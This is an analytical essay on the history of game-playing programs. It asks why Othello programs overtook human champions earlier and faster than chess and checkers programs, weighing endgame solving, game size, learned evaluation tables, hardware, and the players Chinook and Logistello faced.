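But the same search depth gave programs a much larger advantage over human champions in Othello than in chess. An Othello program that searched thirteen plies with a good evaluation function won 6–0, while Deep Blue, searching to the same depth in chess, narrowly beat a player whom many people still thought was better. The number of legal moves explains why Othello programs needed less computing power to reach a given depth, but not why that depth helped so much more against a human champion.

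### An ending that programs can solve

Every Othello move fills a square, so the game can't last more than 60 moves and can't return to an earlier position. A program that can solve positions with n empty squares therefore plays the last n moves perfectly in every game. If it can solve positions with one more empty square, it has one fewer move on which it can make a mistake.

The human can then improve his position only before the solved part begins. If he is behind at that point, he has lost. If he is ahead, he has to play about n/2 moves without giving the win away, against a program that will exploit any mistake.

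How often he succeeds depends on his accuracy. In the 1980 world championship final, the players found a best move about 87 percent of the time from move 46 onwards, as IAGO's analysis in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* shows. Some of their mistakes only changed the margin, so the chance of keeping a win on any one move should be higher. The table gives both 87 percent, as if every mistake lost the game, and 95 percent, as if fewer than half did:

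| Empties the program can solve | Moves on which it can still go wrong | Human moves left after that | Chance of keeping a win at 87% per move | At 95% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–52 | 4 | 57% | 81% |
| 14 | 1–46 | 7 | 38% | 70% |
| 24 | 1–36 | 12 | 19% | 54% |

Frey expected programs to solve positions with about eight empty squares left. IAGO managed about 14, and Logistello about 24. The exact percentages aren't meaningful because real positions vary too much. In a lopsided position nearly any move wins, while a close one may have a single winning move that looks terrible. But even at the more generous accuracy, a player who has outplayed Logistello for 36 moves still fails to win almost half the time.

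Endgame solving can't explain all of the programs' progress before 1994, because BILL improved on IAGO in the middle game. Solving the ending probably gave programs an early advantage over people, but they needed a decent middle game to use it.

Checkers is a more serious problem for this explanation, because programs could play its endings perfectly too.

### The smaller game that held out longer

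Checkers is smaller than Othello by every common measure. It uses only 32 of the board's 64 squares. Each can be empty or hold a man or a king of either colour, so there are at most 5^32, or about 2 × 10^22, positions. For Othello, the Chessprogramming wiki cites the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis's upper limit of 10^28 positions. Chess is far larger, with about 5 × 10^42 ways to place all 32 chessmen on the board, although many of these can't occur in a game.

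| | Checkers | Othello | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares in use | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Possible contents of a square | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Legal moves per turn | Fewer than in Othello | About 10 | About 35 |
| Length of a game | No fixed limit | At most 60 moves | No fixed limit |
| Positions, roughly | At most 2 × 10^22 | At most 10^28 | More than 10^40 |
| Pieces on the board | Decrease | Increase | Decrease |

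Othello also has far fewer possible games than chess. Ten choices on each of 60 moves make 10^60 sequences, close to Allis's estimate of 10^58. Chess passes 10^60 sequences after 39 plies, or about twenty moves by each player.

The size of the game does not fully explain the order in which programs overtook the best human players at checkers, Othello, and chess. Chess, the largest of the three, did come last in terms of playing strength. But checkers is the smallest, and its champion, Marion Tinsley, was still beating the best program in 1992.

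In *Man Versus Machine*, Schaeffer describes Tinsley's match that August against Chinook, a program Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had built. Chinook ran on a computer with eight processors and looked at least 20 plies ahead in many positions. Its endgame database covered all 20 billion positions with four pieces against three and about 40 percent of the 111 billion with four against four. Whenever the search reached one of these positions, the database gave the exact result.

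The database may have saved Chinook from losing the first game. Chinook rated its position as bad, and Schaeffer told a colleague he was sure they would lose. Then the search found a line, 21 plies deep, to an ending that the database listed as a draw.

That was not enough to beat Tinsley. He won the fifth game and drew the other six of the first seven, missing a win in the seventh. Before the match, Schaeffer had publicly predicted that Tinsley would win 4–0 or 5–1, and privately he feared worse.

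Chinook, the checkers program, searched deeper than any Othello program of its time and played billions of endings perfectly, but it was still weaker than the best human, Tinsley. Perfect endgame play wins only if the opponent makes mistakes, and Schaeffer writes that Tinsley rarely did. He thought Tinsley played more like a machine than Chinook, which sometimes made the mistakes of a talented young player. In Othello, even the world champions Shaman and Murakami couldn't rely on finding the right move with five empty squares left.

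Draws also protected Tinsley. Six of the first seven games in London were drawn, and a checkers champion who is slightly outplayed can often still draw. Draws are rare in Othello, so a champion who is slightly outplayed usually loses.

The date for checkers also depends heavily on one player, Tinsley. Chinook came second to him at the 1990 US Open, and in the summer of 1992 it beat two other leading players, Don Lafferty and Lowder, in tournament matches. It wasn't clearly ahead of everyone else, since it also lost to Lafferty that July and to two other players in August. But without Tinsley, programs might well have reached the top of checkers by about 1990 to 1992, inside the range of dates for Othello. The order in which programs overtook people at the two games is therefore weak evidence of which game is easier for a computer.

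### Knowledge that fits in tables

Search needs an evaluation function, and a good one is fairly easy to build for Othello. Each square is empty, black or white, so a line of eight squares has only 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements. In chess, a square can be empty or hold any of twelve pieces, so a line of eight has up to 13^8, or about 816 million. An Othello program can store a separate value for every arrangement of a line, but a chess program of the 1990s couldn't have stored that many values or found enough games to set each one sensibly.

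The lines also contain relevant information, since they determine which moves are legal. Buro found that the fitted values captured much more than the features he had meant his patterns to approximate.

Training examples were also easy to produce. The games that Logistello first learned from took two years to collect, but programs played them without an expert's help. By contrast, the checkers expert Norman Treloar designed Chinook's knowledge and went through its opening book by hand. When Schaeffer's team revised this knowledge before the match, the new version won 53.5 percent of its games against the old one, a difference too small to be significant.

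Buro called Logistello the second breakthrough for machine learning in games, after the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Perhaps Othello wasn't special, and programmers of other games had not tried hard enough to learn an evaluation function from data. Buro partly agreed. He named chess and go as attractive candidates for his method, and thought that better programs for both depended on better evaluation functions.

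The timing is a further difficulty, because BILL didn't learn from games until 1988. If programs overtook the best players as early as 1986, they did so with largely hand-made evaluation functions. Learned evaluation would then explain why Logistello was so far ahead in 1997, but not why programs overtook people. If they did so nearer 1994, learning may have been decisive.

### A game with one misleading book

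Othello players outside Japan had very little analysis to study in 1980, while chess players had centuries of it. The only English book, *How to Win at Othello* (1977), was co-written by Hasegawa, the game's inventor, but Rosenbloom considered it misleading. Rosenbloom, who wasn't a serious player, had no expert tournament players to consult either, so the strategy section of *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* contains only what he and a few colleagues had worked out.

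American players had begun to publish their own analysis by then. Othello Quarterly was running articles on strategy by 1979 and an article on Japanese openings in the summer of 1980. The American rating scale also suggests how new the game was. It had a class called senior master for ratings above 1,999, but the highest rating in the country belonged to Cerf, who was only a "high expert". A few months earlier he had become world champion. (The people who designed the scale may simply have left plenty of room at the top.)

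When a game is young, even the best players haven't yet learned to play it well, so programs can catch them sooner. The gap in skill between beginners and champions is also smaller than it will be later, so programs take less time to get from one level to the other.

But the lack of a decent English book is no evidence of what the best players knew, because they were in Japan, where the game was much better established. Rosenbloom describes Othello as the country's second most popular board game, after go, and *About the players* calls the national championship the toughest regular tournament for human players. Japanese players won 18 of the first 23 world championships.

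Seven years of competition among thousands of people could produce very good players, though probably not the best possible. Nobody has measured how much human play improved between 1980 and 1997, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remained. According to Murakami, by the time of the Princeton match top players had analysed openings past move 20, and sometimes past move 30, in a game of 60 moves.

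Twenty-four years of organised play did not help Logistello's human opponent in 1997. If people had lost mainly because they were inexperienced, they should have started to catch up as the game matured, but the gap grew. Inexperience could still have let programs draw level a few years sooner in the 1980s.

### What the microcomputers showed

Microcomputers beat most of the mainframes in the tournaments of 1980 and 1981, and in 1997 an ordinary PC beat the world champion. These results might suggest that hardware hardly mattered in Othello.

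The mainframe programs in the early tournaments could use only part of their computers' speed, so differences between the programmers' ideas mattered more. Those tournaments provide little evidence about what would have happened if all the computers had been a hundred times slower.

Logistello's PC searched about 640 times as many positions per second as IAGO's mainframe had sixteen years earlier. If each extra ply multiplies the search time by four, as it did for IAGO, Logistello could search four to five plies deeper in the same time. Some of the gain came from better programming, but a large part must have come from faster processors. Searching even one or two plies deeper gave an Othello program a clear advantage over an otherwise equal one, so Logistello would have been much weaker on a computer from 1981.

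Unlike chess and checkers, Othello didn't require an unusual computer. IBM built special chips to reach the top in chess, and Silicon Graphics lent the checkers program Chinook an eight-processor machine for its match with Tinsley. Othello programmers could use whatever computers were on their desks or in their departments. They didn't have to wait for a sponsor with a large budget, so their programs probably overtook people some years earlier than they otherwise would have.

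### Methods from older games

Rosenbloom built IAGO largely from parts that other people had developed for other games. His paper says where he got them:

| Part of IAGO | Earlier work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Trying moves first that did well elsewhere | John McCarthy's killer heuristic | 1957 |
| A table of good replies to each move | Richard Cichelli's work on computer chess | 1973 |
| Iterative deepening | David Slate and Larry Atkin's chess program | 1977 |
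| The way it weights the terms of its evaluation | Hans Berliner's backgammon program | 1980 |

Some chess programmers also wrote Othello programs, including Atkin, Frey, and Dan and Kathe Spracklen, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

Rosenbloom knew little about game programming, by his own account, but he built IAGO in only about five months because he could use methods that chess programmers had taken more than twenty years to develop.

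Othello programmers could borrow the search methods of chess programs, but they had to work out for themselves what makes an Othello position good. A chess program can play fairly well by counting pieces, as long as it keeps searching until the captures are over. In Othello every move is a capture, so the count keeps changing. According to the wiki, the game has no equivalent of the quiet positions at which chess programs stop their search.

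Borrowed methods can't explain why Othello programs reached the top before chess programs, because chess programmers had the same methods earlier and knew them better. Rosenbloom wrote in 1981 that chess programs were fast approaching master level, but they took another sixteen years to beat the world champion.

The late start does explain most of the short crossing. Suppose Othello had been on sale in the early 1950s, when Arthur Samuel was working on his checkers program. Frey's ranked list of squares, which was good enough to beat adult beginners, needed only a test for legal moves, and a computer that could play checkers could have run it. Programs would then have passed Othello beginners at about the time AI Impacts gives for checkers, 1956. They would still have needed the faster computers and better methods of the 1980s to reach the best players, so the end of the crossing would hardly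 have moved:

| Game | Programs pass beginners | Programs pass the best players | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, as it happened | 1977–1980 | 1986–1994 | 6–17 |
| Othello, with a start in the 1950s | 1956 | 1986–1994 | 30–38 |
| Checkers | 1956–1961 | 1994 | 33–38 |

If work on Othello programs had started early, they would have taken about as long to overtake people as checkers programs did. This estimate could be off by a few years in either direction. Twenty more years would have let people get better at the game, making them harder to overtake, but would also have given programmers more time to work on it.

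By this account, the rules of Othello and the minds of its players explain very little of how quickly programs overtook people, but they help explain why it happened early. Othello programs probably overtook people before chess programs did mainly because Othello has fewer legal moves, which let a cheap computer search as deep as Deep Blue. The difference from checkers more likely came from the human opponents. Othello players made mistakes in the last five moves, while the checkers program Chinook had to face Marion Tinsley, who rarely made mistakes.
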